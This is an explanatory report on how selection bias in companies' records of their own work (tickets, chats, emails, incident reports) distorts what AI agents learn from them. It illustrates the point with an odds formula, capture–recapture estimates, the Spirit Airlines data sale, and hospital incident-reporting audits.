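# Selection bias in organizations' records of their own work, and what AI agents learn from them

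## How work becomes a record, and how AI agents learn from it

Selection bias is the error that occurs when some kinds of cases are more likely than others to enter a set of data. Statisticians know it best from surveys and medical studies, but it also affects organizations' records of their own work. Most of a company's tickets, chats, emails and incident reports exist because somebody had a reason to write. A shop clerk who gives an ordinary refund has little reason to write anything, but one who wants to refund a customer without a receipt has to ask a manager, and the question and answer may stay in a chat thread for years.

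Selection bias in these records matters more now that AI agents learn from them. An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps and can use tools such as search, email and databases. Companies give agents their records to search, and AI developers buy such records to train new agents. An agent may have only old tickets to learn from, whereas a new employee also watches colleagues work and soon finds out how unusual the tickets are.

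In this report, the archive is the stored tickets, chats, emails, reviews and reports that an agent searches or trains on. A routine case is work that staff handle in the usual way, without discussion. An exception is work that departs from the usual handling and needs its own decision.

### From event to archive

Suppose a customer returns a coat after five weeks, and the clerk gives a refund even though the shop's policy allows only thirty days. Five things have to happen before an AI agent can learn of this exception. First, the clerk has to notice that the case is unusual, which won't happen if they never look at the date. Second, the clerk has to think it worth writing down. Third, the note has to go somewhere the company keeps records, such as a ticket system, rather than being passed on only by word of mouth. Fourth, the record has to survive deletion schedules, software changes and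 the closing of old mailboxes. Fifth, someone has to include that store of records in what the agent may search or train on.

Public databases of AI failures fill up in much the same way. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and its entry in such a database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognize it as an AI failure, and a record of it has to be made and survive. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope. Biases along the way, including media interest, language and the incentive to keep quiet, "compound multiplicatively", according to the paper. If a chatbot shocks an American user and the story goes viral, the incident will probably enter the database. A credit-scoring model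 that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may run for years, and its owner may replace it before anyone identifies the pattern.

The capture stage can depend on very few people. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database, one of the two databases they examine, had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Judging by their correspondence with the database, most contributors send in what they happen to read.

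One case in the same paper gives some idea of the scale of the loss. The researchers looked at how many conversations US users have each year in which a chatbot encourages, or fails to discourage, suicide or self-harm. After removing duplicates and general trend stories, they found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 in the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. From usage figures and from rates published by OpenAI, they estimated 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Those estimates apply one company's figures to the whole industry, and the news reports behind the monitor mostly concern physical harm, a much narrower category than bad replies. But even if the estimates were a hundred times too high, the corrected figures would still be more than 10,000 times the monitor's counts.

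The number of incidents rose, but the share of conversations that went wrong fell from about 60% to about a third, because conversations in which users sought this kind of support grew faster, from an estimated 4 million to 12 million. Anyone who looked only at the count of incidents could easily have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per conversation. Mengesha and colleagues write that a raw count mixes how likely people are to report harm, how much exposure there is, and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure.

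A company's archive differs from an incident database in two ways. First, it covers ordinary work as well as harm, so the distortion comes from how differently the filters treat routine cases and exceptions. Second, its last filter is a decision by an owner or seller, who can withhold a whole category of records at once.

The same multiplication applies here. If each of the five filters is two and a half times as likely to let through an exception as a routine case, together they favor exceptions by about 98 to one, even though no single filter would look badly skewed if inspected alone.

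### Record rate, base rate and the odds formula

The record rate is the share of cases of a given kind that leave a written trace in the archive. It equals the product of the pass rates at the five filters, each taken among the cases that got through the one before. The base rate is how common a kind of case is in the work itself, whether or not anyone recorded it. An agent that reads the archive observes neither of these. It observes a mixture of the two, and the mixture has a simple form when one writes it in odds, meaning the number of exceptions divided by the number of routine cases:

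archive odds of an exception = true odds × (record rate of exceptions ÷ record rate of routine cases)

If the work contains E exceptions and R routine cases, with record rates e and r, then the archive holds eE exceptions and rR routine cases. The archive's ratio of exceptions to routine cases is therefore eE ÷ rR, which equals (E ÷ R) × (e ÷ r).

A hypothetical retailer handles 10,000 refund requests, of which 200 are exceptions and the rest are routine. About 90% of the exceptions leave a discussion in the archive, compared with 1% of the routine cases.

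| | In the work | Record rate | In the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Routine cases | 9,800 | 1% | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 278 |
| Share of exceptions | 2% | | 65% |

If 200 of 10,000 cases are of one kind, the odds of that kind in the work are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. Those cases are 90 times as likely to be recorded as the others, so their odds in the archive are 90 to 49. A kind of case that makes up 2% of the work therefore makes up about 65% of the archive.

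The number of requests cancels out of the formula, so it doesn't affect the share of discussions that concern exceptions. A retailer with ten million requests and the same habits would have an archive of 278,000 discussions, and 65% of them would still concern exceptions. More data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

The error can be large even without extreme neglect of routine work. If the retailer's staff wrote up 10% of routine refunds, despite having no obvious reason to, the archive would hold 980 of them and exceptions would make up about 16% of the total, still nearly eight times the true share. The distortion disappears only when routine refunds and exceptions are recorded at the same rate, whether high or low.

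Someone who knows both record rates can divide the archive odds by 90 to recover the true odds of an exception, 1 to 49. Without the rates, the archive alone can't show how common exceptions are. The same 278 discussions could have come from a much smaller retailer with 309 requests, 200 of them exceptions, whose staff wrote up 90% of each kind. Exceptions would then be 65% of the work. Distinguishing the two retailers requires a fact from outside the discussions, such as the number of refunds in the payment system.

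The formula counts cases, not the amount of text a language model reads about each one, and exceptions produce more text. If each discussion of an exception ran to ten messages and each discussion of a routine refund to one, the archive would contain 1,800 messages about exceptions and 98 about routine refunds. About 95% of the messages would then concern 2% of the work.

Reweighting can reduce overrepresented exceptions to their proper share of the records, but it can't correct for tacit refusals. A tacit refusal is an action not taken, or a request not made, because people know it is unacceptable, with nothing in writing about it. For example, no clerk asks a manager for permission to send a stranger's refund to the clerk's own bank card, and nobody writes a note about not having asked. Tacit refusals have a record rate of zero, so the archive contains no examples to reweight.

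### Three ways an agent meets an archive

The first is retrieval. A search program finds archive passages that resemble the agent's question and adds them to the model's input while the agent works, without changing the model itself. If the search drew five passages at random from the retailer's 278 discussions, about three would concern exceptions. Real search programs rank passages by how closely they match the question, so the actual share depends on the wording. A query about a late return will mostly bring up arguments about late returns. An agent that also retrieves the refund policy can compare those arguments with it.

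Fine-tuning, the second, is further training of an existing model on chosen data. It adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model's output resembles the data more closely, so the proportions in the data directly affect what the model learns. A model fine-tuned on the retailer's discussions learns that a refund usually comes with a dispute. Retrieval leaves a list of the passages the agent was given, but after fine-tuning nobody can easily tell which tickets influenced a decision. Deleting a misleading ticket from the archive also does not undo its effect on the model.

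An agent can also practice in a simulated workplace, an imitation company with an inbox, a chat system, files and a set of tasks. The agent attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more likely. People in the industry call these workplaces "RL gyms". Futurism's *Whale Fall* describes a young industry that builds them, partly from real companies' data, and cites a report by The Information that the AI developer Anthropic was considering spending $1 billion on them in a year. The archive can bias both the tasks and the scoring. Builders who copy tasks from old tickets can include only situations that produced a ticket. If they also treat the recorded outcome as the right answer, the agent scores well by matching what people decided in the cases that people argued about.

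These effects follow from how the methods work, but researchers have so far run few experiments to measure how strongly they show up in agents' behavior.

### The trade in work archives

AI developers trained the first large language models mainly on public text from the internet, which contains little of what employees write to one another. Demand for that private material has created a market. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* summarizes reporting by Forbes on startups that sell their emails and their messages from Slack, a workplace chat service, as they shut down, some for hundreds of thousands of dollars. The firms that handle the closures arrange the sales. One of them, SimpleClosure, runs a service called Asset Hub, where a company that is closing can sell its chats, emails and code, supposedly after anonymization. CCW Digital reports that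 SimpleClosure has handled more than 100 deals, some of them in six figures, and that the data goes into practice environments for AI models.

Companies can sell records of their work while still in business. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, told reporters that it also licenses operational data from "leading companies", according to ITPro. Its spokesperson said the records "show how real work gets done", but they can only show how people did the work they wrote about.

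A company's records are much easier to sell after it fails, because it no longer has customers and staff to keep or competitors to guard its mail from, and its creditors want money. Whether records get through the last filter therefore depends partly on the company's fate, which adds a selection of companies to the selection of cases. An archive from a failed firm will probably include its last months, with unpaid suppliers and staff departures, and an agent that learns from many such archives may overestimate how often ventures fail. The archives also contain a great deal of work by competent people whose employer ran out of cash, so not everything in them is a bad example.

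### The Spirit Airlines sale

The largest sale made public so far came from Spirit Airlines, a US budget carrier that entered bankruptcy proceedings in August 2025 and canceled all its flights on May 2, 2026. In June, the court approved procedures for auctioning its assets. On August 14, Spirit chose Google as the winning bidder for its corporate data at $10 million, according to court filings reviewed by PPC Land (2026). Mercor placed the backup bid, at $7.5 million.

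The package included about 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, another workplace chat service. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) also lists calendars, spreadsheets, project documents, human resources information, financial databases and audits. The package also included about 30 million lines of code, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), but not some 97.5 million passenger profiles. PhocusWire also lists customer complaints. Google said it would use the data to improve its products and AI models after a third party removed personal information.

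Complaints tend to over-represent problems, but Spirit's data included more than complaints and chats. Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* reports that the original sale schedule listed records of refunds, flight movements, maintenance tasks and fares among the data that could be transferred after de-identification. Tables like these normally have a row for every event, including those nobody discussed. A November court filing describes a process meant to preserve the links between the remaining records. If the links between the refund table and the messages survive, Google could count Spirit's routine refunds and compare them with the discussions. The retailer's 278 discussions do not allow that comparison by themselves. Whether Google plans to make it is not public.

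The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, the union of Spirit's cabin crew, objected within days, and its objection delayed the sale. The terms of the sale gave passengers some protection but employees very little. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) point out in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that the data on offer went back to 1986 and contained disciplinary and performance records. ch-aviation's *US unions oppose Spirit-Google safety data sale* reports that pilots' unions, supported by the industry group Airlines for America, opposed including confidential safety information.

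On October 8 members of Congress took up both points in a letter to the heads of Google and Spirit, which the Office of Rep. Hoyle (2026) published. They asked for stronger protection of disciplinary records and for the complete exclusion of voluntary safety programs. The letter names three such programs besides fatigue management. In the Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report hazards and their own mistakes. Flight Operations Quality Assurance collects data from aircraft on ordinary flights. In Line Operations Safety Assessments, trained observers sit in the cockpit and note how crews deal with problems. The lawmakers argued that "airline safety relies on voluntary reporting by pilots and other employees", and that disclosure would threaten future cooperation. Releasing records at the last filter can lower the record rate at the second, because people who expect an outsider to read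 their reports may stop writing them.

Google and Spirit conceded much of this in November. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that Google pledged to exclude health and medical data, alcohol and drug test results, identification documents, and safety and disciplinary records. Vasile (2026), in *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data*, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds performance reviews, payroll information, and grievance and arbitration filings. Google also accepted stricter de-identification, with an independent check, and promised not to try to identify anyone. The sale still covered most of the data Google had originally sought, including the emails and chats. The union withdrew its objection on condition that the court's order match these terms, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17.

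The case for these exclusions is strong, and the lawmakers' argument about safety reports would hold even if no one's privacy were at stake. But the exclusions cover the records that could teach the most about risk and prohibition. A disciplinary file is one of the few places where a company writes down that someone broke a rule, and which rule. Grievance and arbitration filings also contain the argument over whether the rule existed. Safety reports describe near misses, and two of the programs in the letter also document flights on which nothing went wrong. The emails and chats probably still contain fragments of the same events, but not how they were judged.

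Removing such records can even make an archive look more representative. Suppose that before giving its 278 discussions to an agent, the retailer removed every one that had led to action against an employee, and that these made up half of the exceptions. Ninety exceptions and 98 routine cases would remain. The share of exceptions would fall from 65% to 48%, closer to the true 2%, but the agent would lose the cases in which somebody said a refund was wrong.

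## Finding out why each source records some cases and omits others

An archive usually combines several sources, and their gaps have different causes. A ticket system may lack ordinary refunds because nobody needed help with them, while the same company's email may lack a harassment complaint because the person affected was afraid to send one. An agent searching for either case finds nothing, so anyone preparing a source for an agent can start by asking what triggers an entry, who writes it, who the writer expects to read it, and what a gap means.

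Asking the people who write the entries usually answers these questions better than reading the entries does. At the hypothetical retailer, a clerk posts in the chat when a refund needs a manager's approval, and writes for a manager who knows the policy and wants to decide quickly. A day without messages could mean that no refund needed approval, that the manager was at the next till, or that the clerks had stopped asking for it. Someone who worked there that week could probably tell which.

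The table gives typical answers for five common sources. They are inferences from how companies use these systems, and a company should replace them with its own.

| Source | What triggers an entry | Who writes it | For whom | What a blank can mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | A request or fault that nobody can settle on the spot | Customers, support staff, monitoring software | Whoever handles the case next; managers who count closed tickets | No problem; a fix by phone; a customer who gave up |
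| Chats | A question that a colleague can answer faster than a manual | Any employee | Colleagues who know the context | No need to ask; a talk in person; deleted messages |
| Code and document reviews | A change that needs approval | The reviewer and the author | The author; people who later maintain the work | A sound change; a reviewer who barely read it |
| Incident reports | Harm or danger above a reporting threshold | The staff involved, or a safety team | Managers, regulators, possibly a court | No incident; an unnoticed near miss; fear of blame |
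| Email | A need for agreement or proof, often between teams or companies | Any employee, managers especially | The recipients, and anyone who may read it later | No need for agreement; a phone call; a sender who avoided writing |

One source may need several rows if its records are created for different reasons. For instance, monitoring software opens a ticket whenever a server passes a fixed limit, whereas a support worker opens one when it seems worth the trouble. Review systems have an advantage over chats because they usually record an approval even when the reviewer made no comment. This makes it possible to count such approvals, but not to tell how many of the reviewers read the change.

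### What the reader already knows

Writers leave out what they expect their readers to know. The philosopher Paul Grice described this habit in conversation as a maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. A clerk who asks a manager to approve a refund after five weeks doesn't add that the policy allows thirty days, or that most refunds need no approval. The manager already knows these facts, but an agent that reads the message later may not.

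Human readers also use the maxim in reverse. If a colleague remarks that a supplier delivered on time, the listener may well infer that the supplier is often late, since the remark would otherwise be pointless. An agent that treats remarks as a fair sample of deliveries would conclude that the supplier is usually on time. AI researchers use the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between how often people write about something and how often it happens.

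Written records can show the same habit that Grice described in conversation. In a 1967 study, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, with Egon Bittner, found it in the patient folders of a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles. The study is also available in German as Garfinkel (2000), *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* ("Good" organizational reasons for "bad" clinic records). The notes in the folders resembled remarks to someone who could fill in what was left unsaid. To understand them, a reader had to know how a typical case ran, when staff usually wrote such notes and how they normally dealt with patients. The researchers kept finding gaps in folders that the clinic's own doctors could read without difficulty.

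### Records that serve the people who keep them

Garfinkel and Bittner wanted to learn how the clinic chose patients for treatment, so their coders searched the records of 661 cases. The coders could read the patient's sex directly from the record in 99.5% of cases and age in 91%, but occupation in only 39% and education in 35%. This was partly because a clinician can see a patient's sex at a glance, whereas asking about a patient's working life takes time.

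Garfinkel doubted that money for more clerks would have solved the problem. Staff had little reason to collect facts for some unknown future purpose, and candor could hurt their careers. His main explanation was that the clinic kept folders in case it ever had to show that it had treated a patient properly. The coders' findings fit this explanation. The folders included the name of the clinician at the intake interview in 99.7% of cases, the reason for turning a patient away in 71%, and the patient's motivation for therapy in only 28%. The decision of the intake conference, where staff discussed whether to accept someone, appeared in 72%, but whether staff had planned or improvised that conference appeared in under 10%. An agent would learn much more from these folders about what the clinic decided than about how it reached the decision.

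A clinician who took a form seriously might answer yes or no when neither was right, because the form offered no other choice. A small change in procedure could also change what a term on the form meant, even though the wording stayed the same. The same can happen to a company's "resolved" field if managers change the rules for closing tickets, so an agent reading ten years of tickets would find the word used with two meanings.

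These percentages come from one clinic with paper files, so they won't carry over to a modern ticket system. The motive probably will, wherever someone may later use a record to judge the person who wrote it. Ngin's sociological study, *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, provides similar evidence. It distinguishes administrative from clinical recordkeeping. The patient's medical record includes most documents from administrative recordkeeping but omits most from clinical recordkeeping, which nurses find more useful in their work. A company that gives an agent its official tickets may likewise be leaving out the private notes its staff work from.

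### Silence about problems

Employees often know about a problem and don't raise it. In 2000 the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed a theory of why this can become normal across a whole organization. *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of the theory, traces it to managers' fear of criticism, especially from subordinates, and to many managers' beliefs that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Employees notice, compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless. Management may then take their silence as a sign of consensus and success, and an agent could misread an archive without complaints in the same way.

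*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance and other industries. Of these, 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses even though they thought it important. The most common issue was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% of the 40 mentioned, followed by problems with the organization's processes or performance (35%), pay (27.5%), ethics or fairness (20%) and harassment or abuse (17.5%). Their reasons for staying silent included fear of a label such as "troublemaker" (30%), damage to relationships (27.5%), futility (25%) and retaliation (22.5%).

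Having more writers doesn't necessarily fill these gaps. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet about an issue, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about it and were also uncomfortable raising it. A problem that a whole team knows about can therefore be missing from every message the team sends to management.

The sample was only 40 part-time business students, all volunteers for a study about speaking up, so 85% is a poor estimate for employees in general. The interviews were also about silence toward superiors. Some of the same complaints may have gone into private messages between colleagues, so it matters whether an archive includes those messages or only what reached a manager. Rank probably matters too. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* summarizes a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence. If junior staff feel more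 powerless, an archive will tend to underrepresent problems that mainly they can see.

Building an archive for an agent can make people less willing to report failures, which was also the lawmakers' worry about Spirit's safety reports. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) propose that organizations record where their rules have failed so that AI systems can learn from it. They also point out that staff may withhold or sanitize these accounts if the record is permanent and carries their names. Several months without a reported failure could then mean either that the agent's rules cover everything or that people have stopped reporting failures.

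Li and Zhao give a formula that shows how much unreported failures matter. Suppose 300 cases in a row reveal no new factor that the rules should have taken into account. If the cases are independent and come from an unchanging mix, one can be 95% confident that such factors turn up in no more than about 1% of cases. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. The calculation assumes that staff report every failure. If they report one in ten at random, the same 300 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 10%.

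### Talk that stays off the record

Some conversations leave no lasting record because the people in them, or their employer, would rather not have one. For years, for example, Google deleted employees' chat messages after 24 hours unless someone switched on a "history" setting, according to Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence*. Even with history on, Google generally kept messages for 30 days to 18 months, the US Justice Department wrote in a motion in its antitrust case over Google's search business. The department also cited internal documents to argue that Google knew staff often used unsaved chats "to discuss sensitive topics".

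Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled against Google in August 2024, wrote that the company had trained employees "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". He imposed no sanctions over the chats because the sanctions the plaintiffs wanted would not have changed the outcome. Google denied mishandling evidence and had already changed its chat policy in 2023. The dispute continued in other courts. Edelman, in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, lists a January 2025 motion in which a group of states alleged that Google told employees to use unsaved chats for work so that the messages would not be available in future lawsuits.

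The default setting deleted both harmless and sensitive chats, so an archive of the remaining ones would mostly contain conversations that somebody had chosen to keep. Nobody can now check how many of the deleted chats concerned serious matters.

Legal caution also affects the wording of messages that survive. A 2011 presentation advised Google's search team to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance", and other guidance recommended adding a lawyer to emails on sensitive issues. An agent that searched for those terms might find little, even if staff often discussed the subject. When a company gives an agent its archive, it might also withhold every email with a lawyer on it.

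### Charting by exception

Nurses in many workplaces leave out routine findings on purpose. In charting by exception, they write notes only about abnormal findings or anything else unusual (WTCS's nursing textbook chapter *7.2 Documenting and Reporting Data*). The method rests on the assumption that findings are normal and staff have completed the care tasks unless a note indicates a problem (Osmosis' training material *Standards & methods of documentation*). A nurse whose patient is stable may not need to write the same thing every shift.

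A blank on such a chart has an agreed meaning, unlike most blanks in a company's archive. But it means "normal" only if the employer has defined the standard and the nurse has compared the patient with it. The College of Nurses of Ontario, the province's nursing regulator, advises workplaces in *Who decides the use of charting by exception?* to have clear policies on what "normal" means and when staff must document an exception. Burke (2013), in *I've been asked to write a new book chapter "Charting by Exception"*, adds that electronic records should include those definitions and the clinician's entry that care met a named standard. Checklists serve a similar purpose, since a tick distinguishes a normal result from a check that nobody made.

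Without such a tick, two readers can interpret the same blank in opposite ways. *Charting by exception*, guidance from the nurses' insurer NSO, warns that a patient's lawyer may treat sparse notes as evidence of negligence, on the premise "not charted, not done".

Suppose nurses should make 1,000 checks, skip 100 of them and find something abnormal in 45 of the other 900. If they chart every abnormal finding and nothing else, the chart has 955 blanks. If the skipped patients had problems at the same rate, 950 of those blanks would belong to patients who were fine. An agent reading the chart would get a fairly accurate picture of how patients were doing, but could not tell that staff had skipped a tenth of the checks.

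The retailer's refund records have the same weakness, since a clerk who never checks the date also leaves no note. The retailer can treat a refund without a note as normal only if it knows that someone, or the till software, checked the date.

### Procedure documents and case records

A case record is a document about one event, such as a ticket, a chat thread or an incident report. Case records are full of failures and disputes but seldom describe the usual course of work. Procedure documents, such as policies and manuals, give the usual rule for how staff should do a kind of work but seldom mention where it has failed.

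Li and Zhao illustrate the first problem with a customer-service policy that tells staff to empathize with an upset customer before discussing a solution. One customer keeps asking how much the refund will be and grows more frustrated with every expression of sympathy. An agent with only the policy would keep sympathizing, while an agent with only complaints like this one might conclude that sympathy is a mistake, because nobody filed a ticket about the customers it had calmed down. In Li and Zhao's analysis, the right response depends on whether the customer needs to be heard or needs a concrete answer, and an agent that can't tell should ask.

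At the retailer, an agent that took the thirty-day policy literally would expect no exceptions, while one that had only the archived discussions would expect far too many. Having both kinds of document helps an agent recognize an ordinary refund and see where managers have made exceptions, but the agent still can't tell how often managers make them.

The division has exceptions. Organizations often respond to an incident by adding a prohibition, so an odd rule in a manual may be the only surviving record of a case. Other failures appear in neither kind of document. Li and Zhao cite Julian Orr's study of copier technicians, who diagnosed difficult machines using "war stories" they told one another, outside the official repair documentation. Li and Zhao base their argument on workplace studies like Orr's and have not tested it on AI agents.

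### Checking which way the skew runs

Archives often exaggerate trouble, but they can also understate it. The employees who kept quiet about harassment and the Google staff who switched to unsaved chats avoided putting serious matters in writing. Even in software projects, where people may have nothing to hide, researchers have found bug records in which developers linked severe bugs to their fixes less often than minor ones.

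A single source can over-represent minor problems and under-represent serious ones. Suppose that 20 of the retailer's 200 exceptions involve suspected theft by an employee, and that managers prefer to discuss these by phone. If 90% of the other 180 exceptions leave a written discussion, but only 5% of the suspected thefts do, the archive will contain 162 ordinary exceptions and one suspected theft. Suspected thefts would then be 10% of actual exceptions but less than 1% of those in the archive. Because only 1% of routine refunds leave a discussion, a suspected theft would still be five times as likely as a routine refund to appear in the archive. Someone who compared only exceptions with routine refunds would find that exceptions are over-represented, as expected, but would miss that few of the serious ones were recorded.

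Anyone assessing a source should therefore ask the four questions separately about minor and serious matters. It helps to ask staff where they would take a matter that could get a colleague fired. If they would phone a manager or walk over to the legal department, finding no such cases in the chat archive is weak evidence that they are rare. Requests that nobody would dare to make are even harder to find, because no source records them.

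## Measuring how far the records depart from the work

Staff can often explain why a source leaves out certain cases, but they rarely know how many. To find out, someone has to compare the archive with a count of the work made without relying on what people chose to write down. This audit gives the record rate for each kind of case. The odds formula then uses those rates to estimate the true share of exceptions from the archive's share.

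### Auditing the record rate

The audit starts with a complete list of the work. Automatic logs of deliveries, payments or code changes are good candidates. At the hypothetical retailer, the till software logs every refund request. A list of payments would be less suitable, because it omits the requests that the clerk refused, and an agent that handles refunds also has to learn when to refuse one.

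Next, the auditor classifies the cases by using the log or re-examining each case, rather than by relying on the archive. If a refund counted as an exception only when somebody had discussed it, every exception would have a record by definition. The retailer's log includes purchase dates and receipt numbers, which are enough to identify late returns and refunds without a receipt. Serious matters such as suspected theft need their own category, since managers may prefer to discuss them by phone.

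The auditor then draws a separate random sample from each kind, because a single sample of 500 from all 10,000 requests would contain only about ten exceptions. If nine of those had left a discussion, the true record rate for exceptions could plausibly be anything from 60% to 98%. For each sampled refund, the auditor searches the archive by date, clerk, amount and refund number, and notes whether any record exists.

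| | Sampled | With a record | Record rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 100 | 90 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| Routine refunds | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The ratio of the two rates is 90, with a 95% interval from about 48 to 167. If 65% of the discussions in an archive concern exceptions, the true share of exceptions could therefore be anywhere from 1.1% to 3.7%. Nearly all of this uncertainty arises because only ten routine refunds left a record, so an auditor can get a better estimate by checking more routine refunds. If every discussion includes the refund number, a program can match the whole log to the archive, and the auditor doesn't need to sample.

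A retailer whose log identifies every exception already knows the base rate, but it still needs the record rates to see which kinds of case an agent will rarely encounter and to weight the records it has.

Even a low rate of false matches can badly distort the ratio. Suppose the search wrongly attaches a discussion to 1% of the refunds that have none. The record rate for exceptions barely changes, but the rate for routine refunds doubles to 2%, so the ratio falls from 90 to 45. Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009), in *Fair and Balanced?*, checked their matching by hand when they linked software changes to bug reports. They found six missed links among 1,500 messages their program had marked as unlinked, and six wrong links among 30,000 it had marked as linked. A retailer could check a few hundred of its own matches by hand in an afternoon.

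### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

Some work has no complete log. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. The share of the second catch that has marks is an estimate of the share of the whole population they caught the first time. This method, called capture–recapture, works for any two lists of cases drawn from the same population.

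Suppose the retailer's till doesn't log purchase dates or receipts, so nobody can list the exceptions. The tickets show 180 of them. A reviewer who hasn't seen the tickets compares a batch of returned goods with whatever paperwork came with them and finds 50 exceptions, 45 of which are also in the tickets. The tickets therefore contain 90% of the exceptions that the reviewer found. If they contain the same share of all exceptions, there must be 200:

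estimated total = tickets × review ÷ cases in both = 180 × 50 ÷ 45 = 200

The two lists together name 185 different exceptions, so the estimated total of 200 implies that another 15 are on neither list. The margin of error from chance alone puts the total between about 185 and 215.

The calculation assumes that both lists cover the same period and that the retailer can tell when two entries describe the same refund. It also assumes independence: an exception with a ticket is no more likely to turn up in the review than one without. Independence is the hardest assumption to defend, because a refund that ends in a shouting match will probably produce a ticket, and the clerk may also mention it to the reviewer. When the same cases tend to appear on both lists, the overlap is larger than it would be under independence, so the estimate is too low.

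In a hypothetical case with 300 exceptions, the tickets record 180, or 60%. If a review finds 50 exceptions independently of the tickets, about 30 of those should also appear in the tickets. If 45 do, the capture-recapture formula estimates the total as 180 × 50 ÷ 45 = 200, which is 100 too low.

The estimate can also be too high if the reviewer deliberately looks for refunds without tickets, or if the retailer fails to recognize that two entries describe the same case. If the retailer missed nine of the 45 matches because of mistyped refund numbers, the estimate would rise to 180 × 50 ÷ 36 = 250.

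In a company's archive, the estimate will more often be too low than too high, because memorable cases tend to appear on both lists, so it's safer to treat the result as a minimum. A third list lets the retailer check whether two of the lists overlap more than they would by chance, but it doesn't help with cases that no list could contain, such as tacit refusals.

### How much patient harm reaches hospital reporting systems

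Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on how often events get recorded, because every patient has a medical record whether or not anyone files an incident report. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice used medical records to check hospitals' incident reporting systems.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) uses a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Medicare is the US public insurance program that mainly covers older people. Coders and nurses screened the patients' records for signs of harm. Physicians then reviewed 420 cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, though not necessarily through a mistake. The inspectors asked the hospitals whether each event was in their incident reporting systems. The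 hospitals answered about 293 events, of which 40 (14%) were in the systems.

Severity seems to have made little difference to whether staff reported an event. They had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death. Although 18 cases are too few for a precise rate, the inspectors also found no significant difference in reporting between lasting and temporary harm across the whole sample. The type of event mattered much more. Staff had reported every fall, but only 1 of 17 catheter problems. An agent that read only these reports could easily conclude that falls are the main danger of a hospital stay. Hospital administrators worried that underreporting might similarly steer their own safety work toward falls and away from harder problems such as blood clots.

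The administrators thought staff had probably not considered 62% of all the events reportable, often because nobody had made a visible mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a type that staff usually did report. All 34 hospitals that had captured an event told the inspectors they wanted staff to report any harm, but none had a list of events that staff must report.

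Not all 40 reports would have reached an agent. Eleven were in specialized systems, such as infection logs, which the hospital's central safety staff could not immediately see. The hospital had not kept the full report for 21 of the 40 and could supply only archived details, such as the date and type of event. That leaves full reports for 19 of the 293 events, or about 6%.

The 14% could be too low or too high. The inspectors asked about the events two years later, and some hospitals may have lost reports or been reluctant to hand them over, which would make the true rate higher. The physicians could find only harm that had left some trace in the medical record, so the comparison left out any event that staff had neither charted nor reported. Counting those events would lower the rate.

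The size of the measured gap depends on what the records are compared with. Classen and colleagues (2011) applied three detection methods to the same 795 patient records from three US hospitals. Voluntary reports identified 4 adverse events, an automated screen of billing codes identified 35, and a review of the records with the Global Trigger Tool identified 354. Reviewers using that tool look for clues such as an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery, and then read further. A hospital that compared its voluntary reports only with the billing screen would have seen a gap but would not have known how large it was.

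The inspectors' 2025 follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, covers patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events. Their systems had captured 94 of the events (35%) and missed 49%. The inspectors couldn't tell for the other 16%, so the capture rate was between 35% and 51%.

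The follow-up counted other surveillance systems as well as incident reports, so the large increase from 14% doesn't necessarily mean that staff had become more willing to write reports than they were ten years earlier. Reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time monitoring 40%. Again, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. They were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures.

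According to a companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside bodies. Hospitals reported five of those, plus seven others voluntarily. An agent that learned only from these outside reports could know of at most 12 of the 266 events, or less than 5%.

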